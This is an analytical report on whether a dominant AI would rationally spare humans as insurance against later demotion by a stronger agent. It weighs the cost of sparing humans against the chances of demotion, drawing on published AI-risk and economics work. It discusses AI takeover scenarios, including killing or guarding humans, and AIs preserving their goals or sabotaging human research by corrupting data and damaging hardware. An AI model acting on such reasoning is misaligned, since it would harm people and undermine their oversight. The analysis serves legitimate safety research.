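# How much risk of losing power would make it rational for a dominant AI to protect the weak

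## The argument and the quantities it depends on

An AI system, or a united group of them, might one day become so powerful that no other known agent could resist it. This report calls such a system a dominant AI. It could protect humans, which here means leaving them alive with enough resources to go on living, or it could take everything. Taking everything is attractive because matter and energy help with almost any goal, and a system that cares nothing for people loses nothing it values when they die.

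One reply appeals to the AI's own interest. An agent that nobody can resist today may meet one that it cannot resist later, such as a newer AI or a civilization from another star. Call that event demotion. If the stronger agent's treatment of the AI depended on how the AI had treated those weaker than itself, then sparing humans would work as a kind of insurance. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

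1. A dominant AI may one day be at the mercy of a stronger agent.
2. Protecting the weak now makes it more likely that the stronger agent will spare the AI.
3. To the AI, that improvement in its prospects is worth more than protection costs.
4. So a self-interested dominant AI will protect the weak.

The argument doesn't require kindness or shared values, but it does require more than a mere possibility that the AI will be demoted. Almost anyone would accept premise 1, which says only that demotion might happen. A one-in-a-trillion chance would satisfy it, yet would justify giving up almost nothing to protect the weak. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which is a claim about amounts.

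### From Seneca to the Meta-Golden Rule

The idea is far older than computers. In *On Master and Slave*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, the Roman philosopher Seneca advised slave owners: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He anticipated the objection that a free man has no master, and answered that Lucilius was still young and might yet get one. He cited Hecuba, Croesus and Plato, who were no longer young when they entered captivity, and well-born young officers whom the massacres of Marius's day had reduced to herding sheep or minding a cottage.

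All of that supports premise 1. For premise 2 the letter offers very little. Seneca mentions no captive who fared better for having been a kind master. His nearest case is Callistus, a former slave who rose so high that the man who had once put him up for sale stood in line at his door and was turned away. But Callistus was settling his own score. The stronger agent in the demotion argument is a third party, with no grievance against the AI and no debt to it. (Seneca had other reasons for his advice too, among them that slave and master come of the same stock.)

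In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, brought an almost identical rule into the discussion of superhuman machines. His symposium paper, published in NASA's *Vision-21*, considered how badly a world of superhuman minds might turn out for humans. He mentioned in passing a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he credited to the mathematician I. J. Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said most of his friends did not believe it, since "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

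Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Vinge's friends were troubled because the Meta-Golden Rule differs from an ordinary bargain, in which one party treats another well because the other can return the favor. Under the rule, the AI helps humans and hopes that somebody else, who gained nothing from that help, will return the favor.

The attribution to Good is uncertain. In place of a reference, Vinge printed a plea for help, saying that he clearly recalled hearing the rule sometime in the 1960s but could not find the source. His search had turned up only related writings on "metalaw", the question of what law might govern dealings with extraterrestrials.

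Good had considered the kind of universe in which such a rule would matter. In *The Chief Entities*, a revision of a 1969 article, Good (1980) reasoned that nearly all civilizations with technology as advanced as ours must have reached that level many millions of years ago. He expected these older civilizations to make themselves known soon after humans built an "ultraintelligent machine", because humans might otherwise become a nuisance. If he was right, a machine that dominated the Earth would be a newcomer among much older powers. Although the rule named after him is more hopeful, he thought fear of retaliation would probably count for more than ethics in galactic politics, at least until "cosmic maturity".

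A forum comment titled *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* gives the modern version of the argument and explicitly compares it to insurance. In an open universe, any agent, however strong, risks meeting a stronger one. Because all agents face this threat, each can insure itself against stronger agents by treating weaker ones well. This at least begins to address Vinge's puzzle, because the stronger agent also has reason to worry about meeting one stronger than itself. It does not yet explain why that agent would bother to find out how the AI had behaved, or would act on what it found.

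### Expected utility, risk and delay

Economists and decision theorists use expected utility to compare a certain loss with an uncertain benefit. They list the possible outcomes of an action, give each one a number for how much the agent values it (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. On this theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest total. For example, a one-in-ten chance of something worth 50, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5, so a rational agent would give up anything worth less than 5 to get that chance.

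Utility need not rise in proportion to resources. The function u(x) gives the value that an agent places on holding a share x of all resources. An agent with linear utility values each additional unit as much as the one before, so it values half of all resources exactly half as much as all of them. The usual example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, since the last ton of steel yields as many paperclips as the first.

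A risk-averse agent values each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose its utility is the square root of its share, and it can have either half of all resources for certain or a coin flip between everything and nothing. The certain half gives it a utility of about 0.71 and the coin flip an expected utility of only 0.5, so it takes the certain half. An agent with linear utility would value the two options equally. Risk aversion matters here because protecting the weak takes a little from an AI when it has nearly everything and benefits it when it might otherwise have nothing.

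The argument also depends on how far off the benefit is, since most agents that economists study care less about a benefit the later it comes. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year would give a benefit 70 years away about half the weight of the same benefit now. At 5% a year, the weight falls to half in about 14 years. A perfectly patient AI would not discount at all.

### The basic test

None of the writers above supplies a formula, but one follows from the premises in a few steps. It needs these quantities:

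| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of demotion | Probability that demotion ever happens |
| q | Responsiveness | How much protecting the weak raises the probability that a stronger agent spares the AI |
| D | Discount weight | Value of a benefit at the time of demotion relative to the same benefit now, from 0 to 1 |
| c | Cost share | Fraction of its total resources that the AI gives up by protecting the weak |
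| s | Retained share | Fraction of total resources that a demoted AI keeps if the stronger agent spares it |

Total resources equal 1. An AI that takes everything now values what it holds at u(1). If a stronger agent later demotes the AI, that agent still spares it with probability r. The AI keeps s if it is spared and nothing otherwise.

An AI that protects the weak holds only 1 − c now. In return, the probability that it receives mercy after demotion rises from r to r + q. We assume everything else is the same whether or not it protects the weak, including how likely demotion is and how well the AI does if it is never demoted.

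Now compare the two. Protection costs the AI u(1) − u(1 − c) today. If demotion happens, protection shifts a probability of q from the outcome worth u(0) to the outcome worth u(s), for a gain of q·[u(s) − u(0)]. Demotion happens only with probability p, and the AI gives benefits at that date the weight D. So the AI should protect the weak if

p·q·D·[u(s) − u(0)] > u(1) − u(1 − c).

The probability r has dropped out. A stronger agent gives the AI a reason to protect humans only if its mercy depends on how the AI behaves, so an agent that spares everyone gives no more reason than one that spares no one. If the AI already expects a 90% chance of mercy however it behaves, q can be at most 10%, and the case for protection is weak because the AI will probably be spared anyway.

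The product of p, q and D is the effective chance m, the discounted probability that protection is what saves the AI. If any one factor is near zero, m is too, even if the others are high. For example, an AI certain to lose power tomorrow still has no selfish reason to protect humans if the stronger agent will not care. With linear utility, the test simplifies to m·s > c. Since s is at most 1, such an AI will protect the weak only if m is larger than c, the share of resources that protection uses.

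Suppose, for example, that an AI gives up 1 unit of utility to protect the weak and that being spared is worth 200. (With linear utility, this could be an AI that gives up a thousandth of its resources and would keep a fifth of them if spared.) Suppose also that the chance of demotion is 10%, responsiveness is 20%, and the discount weight is 0.5. The effective chance is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%, and the expected gain is 1% of 200, or 2 units. This is more than the 1 unit the AI gives up, so protecting the weak is rational.

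If the responsiveness falls to 5% and everything else stays the same, the expected gain falls to 0.5 and protection is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is a responsiveness of 10%. Humans are equally harmless and place the same burden on the AI in both cases, so their survival depends on what the AI believes about an agent it has not met.

The test makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that the AI gives up all the resources needed to protect humans at the start, whereas keeping them alive would use resources over time, and that use might end if the AI were demoted. Second, it holds p fixed, although humans left alive might build a rival AI or help one. Protection would then make demotion more likely, and the AI would have to count that added risk among the disadvantages of protecting them.

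### Other selfish reasons to spare the weak

A dominant AI might also spare humans because it wants to trade with them, fears retaliation, or can live off what they produce. If humans had nothing to sell, could not hurt the AI and made nothing it wanted, those three reasons would disappear, but the demotion argument would still apply because the reward for sparing them comes from someone else.

Trade is the most familiar reason for a powerful AI to spare humans. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks it is broadly wrong to dismiss trade between humans and a superhuman AI on the grounds that humans do not trade with ants ("Why negotiate when you can steal?"). Salib and Goldstein (2026) are also hopeful about trade, provided the law changes. Their game-theoretic models suggest that under present law humans and AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best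 by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property. That may work while courts can still hold an AI to its contracts, but a dominant AI is by definition out of their reach.

Fear of retaliation also requires someone able to retaliate. An AI unsure of its own dominance might spare humans for this reason, but fear does not reliably protect them. In the dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe, each side's best move is to disable the other permanently, so the possibility that a weak party might one day strike back is a reason to eliminate it.

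Economists have given the most attention to the remaining reason, that a strong ruler can live off the output of the weak. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper first posted in November 2025, applied it to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans have the zinc. Thompson began with a benchmark in which governments can still punish the AI for stealing. If humans lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it, the threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc. Thompson then removed the power to punish and worked through three cases.

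In the first case, several equally strong AIs each control their own territory. Humans cannot resist the local AI, but they can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. A patient AI anticipates this and takes only a moderate amount, so that people stay.

The second case has a single AI and nowhere to flee. All that humans can do is produce less, and people who have just lost everything have little reason to go on producing. Thompson borrowed the logic from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats: a ruler who expects to stay has an interest in subjects who prosper, because there is more to take from them. Let G be what the AI gets in the period when it grabs everything, L what it can take in each period after that, and T what it gets in every period if it merely taxes. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. Taxing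 forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and grabbing is worth G + δL/(1 − δ). So the AI prefers to tax if

δ(G − L) ≥ G − T.

With made-up values of 10 for G, 4 for T and 1 for L, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds. (The inequality in the case with rival AIs is the same, except that output falls because people have left.)

Thompson's last case is a one-time encounter, in which the AI has no stake in the future of its victims. Humans move first and produce only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, so it can either pay in advance for future zinc or go elsewhere. It pays if it is patient enough to value zinc delivered later more than going elsewhere now. Otherwise it ignores the humans, who live at subsistence.

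From this Thompson concluded that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. Thompson thinks a digital system with no natural lifespan is unlikely to be impatient. The paper's optimism is compatible even with enslavement, since a patient slave owner would feed, heal and educate the slaves as far as that raised their output.

The argument also assumes that humans hold back something the AI cannot easily get without them, as they do in all three cases. A dominant AI might well break this assumption. Suppose it could clear the humans away and run the mines with its own machines, collecting at least 4 in every later period. Then L is no smaller than T, and no value of δ below 1 satisfies the inequality, so even a patient AI would grab everything.

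Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything might leave the zinc to them, because its own computing power has better uses. But comparative advantage shows only that two parties gain by dividing the work if both are already there, not that what a human makes is worth more to the AI than the land, food and energy the human uses. Similarly, in the one-time encounter, the AI walks away from humans who have produced little, but it might not if it wanted the land they lived on.

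Thompson considered an AI that needs nothing from humans and suggested that humans might bribe it to limit the damage it does, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

The demotion argument's basic test matters when c is positive, that is, when keeping humans alive takes more resources than their output is worth to the AI. If c is negative, the AI will keep humans alive without considering stronger agents. Patience favors protecting humans in both cases. Some safety researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the short term, to make them less prone to seek power. Thompson warned that this could backfire by making a powerful AI more predatory. A short horizon would also weaken the demotion argument, because it pushes D toward zero. Patience alone is enough for Thompson's tax collector, provided that humans produce something worth taxing, but in the demotion argument even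 a perfectly patient AI needs p and q to be large enough to outweigh c.

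## What sparing humans would cost a dominant AI

The cost share c is the easiest quantity in the basic test to estimate, because much of it is a matter of physics. It depends on the total resources the AI could reach. An AI confined to Earth would give up a great deal by leaving the planet's surface to people. Earth is a tiny part of the total for an AI that can build throughout the solar system, and a far smaller part for one that can settle other galaxies. Most people who have estimated the cost share assume that a dominant AI would eventually settle other galaxies.

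### Sunlight and matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplied the best-known figure. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagined an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. How much would it lose by leaving a hole for Earth? Earth is a disk 6,400 km in radius, 150 million km from the Sun. Its share of the light is the area of that disk divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

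π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion.

People could survive on much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Crops turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food, so farming would take roughly a hundred times as much light, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

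Even these figures are far too high for an AI that can leave the solar system. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that anyone starting from Earth could ever affect about 20 billion galaxies, which together give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight. The sunlight that falls on Earth equals 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that total, and the Sun's whole output equals 10⁻²⁰ of it.

The figures for matter are similar. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. Ord estimated the total mass and energy within reach at around 10⁵³ kg, but most of it is dark energy, dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and may be useless. Excluding all of that leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg, and Earth's mass is about 10⁻²⁶ of that.

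None of this shows that the AI would leave Earth alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued that an indifferent AI can consume both the Sun and the biosphere, so long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. From memory, he estimated that a square meter of biosphere holds ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day. Over the whole Earth, that comes to ten days of sunlight, or less than a thousandth of a second of the Sun's total output. But the AI could have this energy early, when it has little else, and use it to think and build faster. Its probes would then leave sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of reach.

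### Delay

Galaxies slip out of reach because the expansion of space is speeding up. Beyond a certain distance, nothing that sets out today can ever arrive, even at the speed of light. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, measured in a way that leaves out the stretching of space, and it shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction of reachable volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

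To a perfectly patient AI, then, a delay of t years costs 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × t, as long as t is not enormous. For an AI with a discount rate, the delay also makes everything it will ever have arrive later, and the cost share becomes roughly 1 − e^(−ρt), since any ordinary value of ρ swamps the loss of galaxies:

| Delay | Cost share, perfectly patient AI | Cost share, discount rate of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
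| One day | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One year | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

The figures for the patient AI barely change if its ships travel at a few percent of the speed of light instead of close to it. They rest on the standard model of cosmology, so the estimate would have to be redone if dark energy turned out to behave very differently.

A dominant AI would lose far more by delaying its expansion than by giving up sunlight. Ord's estimate that three galaxies move out of reach each year amounts to thousands of stars every second, so an AI that waited one second would lose more than if it left the Sun to humans for good. Leaving Earth its light would also cause almost no delay. If the AI needed ten years of the Sun's full output to launch its probes, it would launch about a seventh of a second late.

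Keeping Earth habitable while it builds might delay the AI for longer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this point in a reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI could gain between one billionth and one trillionth more resources by killing humans. He thought the by-products of very rapid industrialization were more likely to threaten human life than a Dyson shell, and that keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

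Ord's rate supports Christiano's estimate. At that rate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, well within Christiano's range, whose ends correspond to delays of five years and just under two days. Christiano added that on views like MIRI's, the delay should be hours or days. If so, Soares should expect an even smaller loss from sparing humans than Christiano does.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a later estimate close to Christiano's. Greenblatt thought that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimated that the AI would give up well under a billionth of what AIs could eventually reach.

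### Supervision

Living humans might also cause trouble, above all by building a rival AI. Soares thought it would be much easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, disagreed, arguing that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what human bodies use. Even if the guards used a hundred times as much as human bodies do, or 10 kilowatts per person, the total would be 8 × 10¹³ watts, which is 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) similarly treats the resources needed to guard humanity as a fraction of whatever the AI sets aside for humanity.

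Christiano thought that a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans, and so reduce the chance of serious trouble from them to much less than one in a billion. The remaining risk matters more than the resources used. If "serious trouble" meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be as bad for the AI, on average, as five years of delay. Christiano's overall estimate therefore holds only if the guards are extremely reliable, or if the worst that humans could do falls well short of taking everything.

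### What makes sparing humans expensive

These low figures apply to an AI that has already defeated its rivals. But an AI may decide what to do about humans while it is still competing with other AIs for dominance. Christiano considered a war between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Growing a few days faster adds almost nothing to the total resources AIs can reach, but it may give one AI a much larger share. Suppose that each day spent keeping Earth habitable lowers an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, and that the winner takes everything. The AI then loses, on average, 1% of all resources for each of those days, about 18 billion times the figure in the table.

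If the rivals could all agree to wait the same number of days, none would lose ground to the others, and sparing humans would again require less sacrifice. Greenblatt therefore listed an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate as one case in which a slight wish to keep humans alive would not be enough. Soares did not expect such contests to last long, because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead.

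A similar calculation applies to a weak AI that is still taking over. It might carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to make them harmless without killing them. In a response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin stressed that humans would fight back and that taking power from them is probably harder without killing them. If sparing people lowered the AI's chance of success from 99% to 98%, c would be about 1%.

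Impatience has an equally large effect. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year loses 50 million times as much from a month's delay as a perfectly patient AI does. Greenblatt's example of an AI too impatient for slight motives to work is one that loses much more than a millionth of its resources' value by waiting a month. A discount rate of only 0.0012% a year is enough for the loss to reach a millionth. Impatience also lowers D, so it weakens the case for protecting the weak in two ways. Greenblatt saw one upside: an impatient AI has less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal.

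How much a dominant AI would give up by sparing humans also depends on how many other groups have the same claim. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined GPT-100 answering a plea for mercy by saying that if humans get an Earth, all the GPT-99s will want one, and then the GPT-98s. The demotion argument can't use the usual reply, that humans are special because they made AI, since the argument recommends mercy toward everyone weaker, regardless of who made whom. If sparing each group used up 10⁻¹⁰ of everything, sparing a billion groups would use up a tenth. But the losses need not add up this way. A single month-long pause could serve every group on Earth, and giving a billion groups a star each would take only 10⁻¹¹ of all starlight. The total becomes large only if each group causes a separate delay.

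### From bare survival to a share of power

So far "sparing humans" has meant keeping them alive, which an AI could do without keeping much else. Greenblatt pointed out that a slightly motivated AI might boil the oceans and house people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. (He counted the second as death if the person would not accept it even on reflection.) More generous treatment costs more, though for a patient AI with no rivals the price rises slowly at first:

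| What humans keep | Basis of the estimate | Cost share |
|---|---|---|
| Life as software only | Greenblatt's guess | about 10⁻¹² |
| Bodily survival, perhaps in shelters | a month's delay | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A living Earth | Greenblatt's guess | probably under 10⁻⁹ |
| All the starlight of the Milky Way | Ord's figures for starlight | about 10⁻⁹ |
| One percent of everything | by definition | 10⁻² |

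An AI could leave humans the light of an entire galaxy and lose no more than it would from a five-year delay. The more the AI can reach elsewhere, the smaller the fraction of its resources it gives up by sparing Earth. But a real share of power, such as 1% of everything, takes the same fraction however big the universe is. The very low estimates of c therefore support, at most, the hope that a dominant AI would let people live. They give no reason to expect that it would let them decide anything important.

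### Whether a low price is a reason to pay

Yudkowsky used the $77 figure to attack an argument he attributed to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They argue that a superintelligence will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault could easily spare $77 but won't send it to you. Whether he buys a $77 cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if he spent $77 apiece on things at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

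Some commenters replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected a man that rich to spare something for the poor would have been right. This makes him a bad example, but the argument still holds because he gives to causes he has chosen. An AI that gains anything from extra energy and nothing from human survival will take even the last half-billionth of the sunlight, because the sacrifice needed to spare Earth being small doesn't give it a reason to make it.

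Yudkowsky's argument requires the AI to want the last half-billionth of the Sun's energy. He thought an AI with a jumble of goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy. A commenter offered the Go program AlphaGo as a counterexample. DeepMind trained it to win, not to maximize its margin, so it often gives away points late in a game it is sure to win. An AI whose goals all had a ceiling like this could spare Earth without giving up anything it wanted.

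The converse of Yudkowsky's point also holds. Even if an AI could easily kill everyone, it would have no reason to unless it gained more than it lost. Another commenter observed that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no reason to.

Christiano agreed that sparing humans would use very few of a dominant AI's resources, but he argued that with so little at stake, even a very weak preference about humans would outweigh those resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought a mind would have to be peculiar to care less than that about the civilization that made it.

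Yudkowsky asked in his essay why the solar system would need to be large if you could make an AI care about people. The size matters because it determines how much the AI has to care for humans to survive. An AI willing to give up at most a billionth of its resources for humans will let them live if that takes a trillionth, but let them die if it takes a thousandth.

But because sparing humans would take so few resources, a slight dislike of people, or a slight wish to do something else with Earth, would just as easily tip the decision against them. Christiano himself put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build an altered version of humanity instead of keeping the people who exist.

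Greenblatt estimated that there was about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would reward them for it, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail. Together, these give roughly a 70% chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. The motive could fail through neglect, since human organizations are bad at carrying out small aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main business. These percentages are guesses, much less secure than the cost estimates.

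In the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares held that an AI would not spare even the 800 gigawatts unless it cared enough about human survival or the consequences of that survival. This is compatible with the demotion argument, since mercy from a stronger agent would be such a consequence. Shulman had complained in 2023 that Soares's case left out an AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond.

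If sparing humans means a month's delay, and the AI would keep a fifth of all resources if it were spared itself, then sparing them is rational when the effective chance m exceeds about one in 12 billion. That threshold is very low, but an AI with linear utility would still refuse to spare humans if it expected to keep only as small a share as it had left to them.

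## How likely and how distant a loss of power is

If sparing humans costs a dominant AI as little as one part in 60 billion of its resources, even a remote danger of losing power could justify it. That depends on p, the chance that a stronger agent ever demotes the AI, and on D, which shrinks the further off demotion is. No dominant AI has ever existed, so there are no past cases from which to estimate p. The alternative is to go through the agents that might one day be stronger: a rival AI, a more capable successor that the AI builds itself, a civilization from another star, and humans who build another AI. (Whoever might be running the AI's world as a simulation would be a fifth.)

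### Rival AIs

An AI can dominate everyone it knows of and still be insecure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a more secure arrangement. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. Even a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were close enough to interfere with it.

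One way to become a singleton is to gain a decisive lead in a technology such as AI. Bostrom later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The leader could then stop others from catching up, especially in technologies its security depends on. If surveillance and similar tools also let it suppress challenges from within, the singleton might be "perpetually stable". Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, though the term also covers a democratic world republic. He also suggested that cryptography might work against some singletons because it makes central control harder.

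If Bostrom is right, the danger from rival AIs is greatest at the start, when a competitor may be only slightly behind, and falls as the leader closes off ways to catch up. The research organization Forethought gives two reasons to expect this decline. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that a global concentration of power, or institutions enforced by advanced AI, could have extremely lasting effects. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new technology has often upset existing powers, and that this disruption could fade as technology matures.

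An AI that shared dominance with other AIs would be less secure than one that ruled alone, because it could lose out to its partners. In the discussion under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter put the chance of several competing AI groups at no more than 80%. The commenter expected such groups to cooperate in taking power from humans, as colonial powers did while fighting each other, and to negotiate an end to their own conflict later.

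The partners would also have reason to try. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalized the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. The claim may predict little about agents in general, since their options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. Tarsney found it more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a member of a ruling group could be in that position.

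### A more capable successor

A dominant AI could also lose power by building an AI more capable than itself. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects most AIs to avoid this. He argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI with different goals would endanger other AIs for the same reasons it is usually thought to endanger humans.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI and gives it a copy of its goal. If each AI counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the two compete for steel, and the new one is better at competing. Giving both a shared goal might not help, because an AI can learn to value something slightly different from what its training rewarded. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor would make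 more paperclips, but it would be a failure by the first AI's standards because it wouldn't make them by bending metal.

An AI that rewrote itself instead of building a separate machine would run the same risk. Salib pointed out that a successor whose goals had drifted would not want to change back, since it would want to preserve its new goals. Protecting the weak would not insure against this, because no earlier AI would be left to spare. So s would be zero unless the successor set something aside for goals it no longer had.

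Salib argued that whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the danger of doing so, and to align the improved version with its own goals. Of the six possible orders, Salib thought it most likely that recognizing the danger would come first and alignment last, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that could improve itself and recognized the danger, but could not yet align the improved version, would wait. Salib therefore predicted that progress would plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". So far AIs have had little influence over the matter, developers already use them to help build better ones, and progress has not plateaued.

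Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs that can improve themselves to do so, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, in the online supplement to their book). But a dominant AI that is patient and has no rivals can wait until improving itself is safe. In the meantime it could run the same program on faster hardware, which Salib considered a relatively low-risk kind of improvement.

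A rival, or the fear of one, would make it dangerous for an AI to wait before building a successor, so the risk from a successor is highest when the risk from rivals is highest. Salib thought a few AIs might agree not to improve, perhaps by showing each other their code. They might also stop humans from building better AIs by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware.

### Civilizations from other stars

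In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three coauthors estimated when civilizations from different stars would meet. They modeled what they call grabby civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. They estimated each of the model's three unknowns from something that humans can observe.

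They first modeled how the chance of a civilization appearing grows over time. If life must pass through n hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than the time available, the chance of completing them all by time t rises in proportion to tⁿ. They estimated n from the timing of events in Earth's history, taking 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as plausible. To estimate how common grabby civilizations are, they assumed humanity's date of appearance is typical of such civilizations.

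The estimate of expansion speed comes from the empty sky. Civilizations that expand slowly would be visible as shapes much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so they already occupy most of the places from which anyone could see them. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light therefore fit the evidence poorly.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues gave detailed figures for two scenarios:

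| Chance of having met another civilization | Half the speed of light, n = 6 | Three-quarters of the speed of light, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

The hazard rate, λ, is the probability per year of an event that has not happened yet. Spreading the probability in the 1% row evenly over the years before it gives a λ of about 0.5 in a billion per year in the slower scenario and 1.7 in a billion in the faster one. One in a billion is a reasonable round figure.

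A dominant AI could meet another civilization without losing power. Hanson and colleagues made no assumption about what happens after such a meeting, and mentioned both war and a peaceful border as possibilities. If both sides had reached the limits of technology, the larger would probably have the advantage. In their simulations the earliest civilizations tend to be the largest, but nobody knows how early humanity is. So if the model is right, one in a billion is closer to an upper limit on the risk of losing power.

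*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding civilizations are easy to see. A survey of infrared data found no obvious case of a civilization turning much of its galaxy's starlight into waste heat. This suggests that conspicuous civilizations of that size are rare or absent, but the survey could have missed a quiet one. Hanson and colleagues accepted that if civilizations make changes too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, the empty sky is not evidence of how fast they expand.

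I. J. Good expected older civilizations to make themselves known soon after humans built an ultraintelligent machine. This looks doubtful on the same model. Non-grabby civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one for even one other non-grabby civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way. The ratio would have to exceed ten million to one for one to be active there today, assuming such civilizations last a million years.

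An AI would also lose more by delaying if it had neighbors. Suppose it would meet them after 500 million years of expansion. If it set out a month late, each border would shift toward it by half the distance it covers in a month. It would lose about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its final volume, which is about fifteen times the loss from cosmic expansion alone but still less than a billionth.

### Insurance or prevention

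An AI that fears demotion can prepare for it or try to prevent it. Economists have a standard way of describing this choice. In a 1972 article, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two things people can do about a danger besides buying insurance. They can make the loss smaller, as a farmer does by storing water in case of drought, or make it less likely, as a shopkeeper does by installing a burglar alarm. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) credits them with this distinction and applies it to the security of countries. Ehrlich and Becker called the first self-insurance and the second self-protection. Since "protection" already has another meaning here, "prevention" is a clearer name for the second.

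Sparing the weak is a form of self-insurance. It gives the AI a better chance of keeping something after demotion, but doesn't make demotion less likely. Suppose responsiveness and the retained share are both one-fifth. With linear utility, sparing the weak then recovers on average a fifth of a fifth, or 4%, of what the AI loses through demotion. Lowering the chance of demotion from 10% to 9.6% would be worth as much. An AI would therefore usually try to prevent demotion first, and the better that worked, the less reason it would have to insure.

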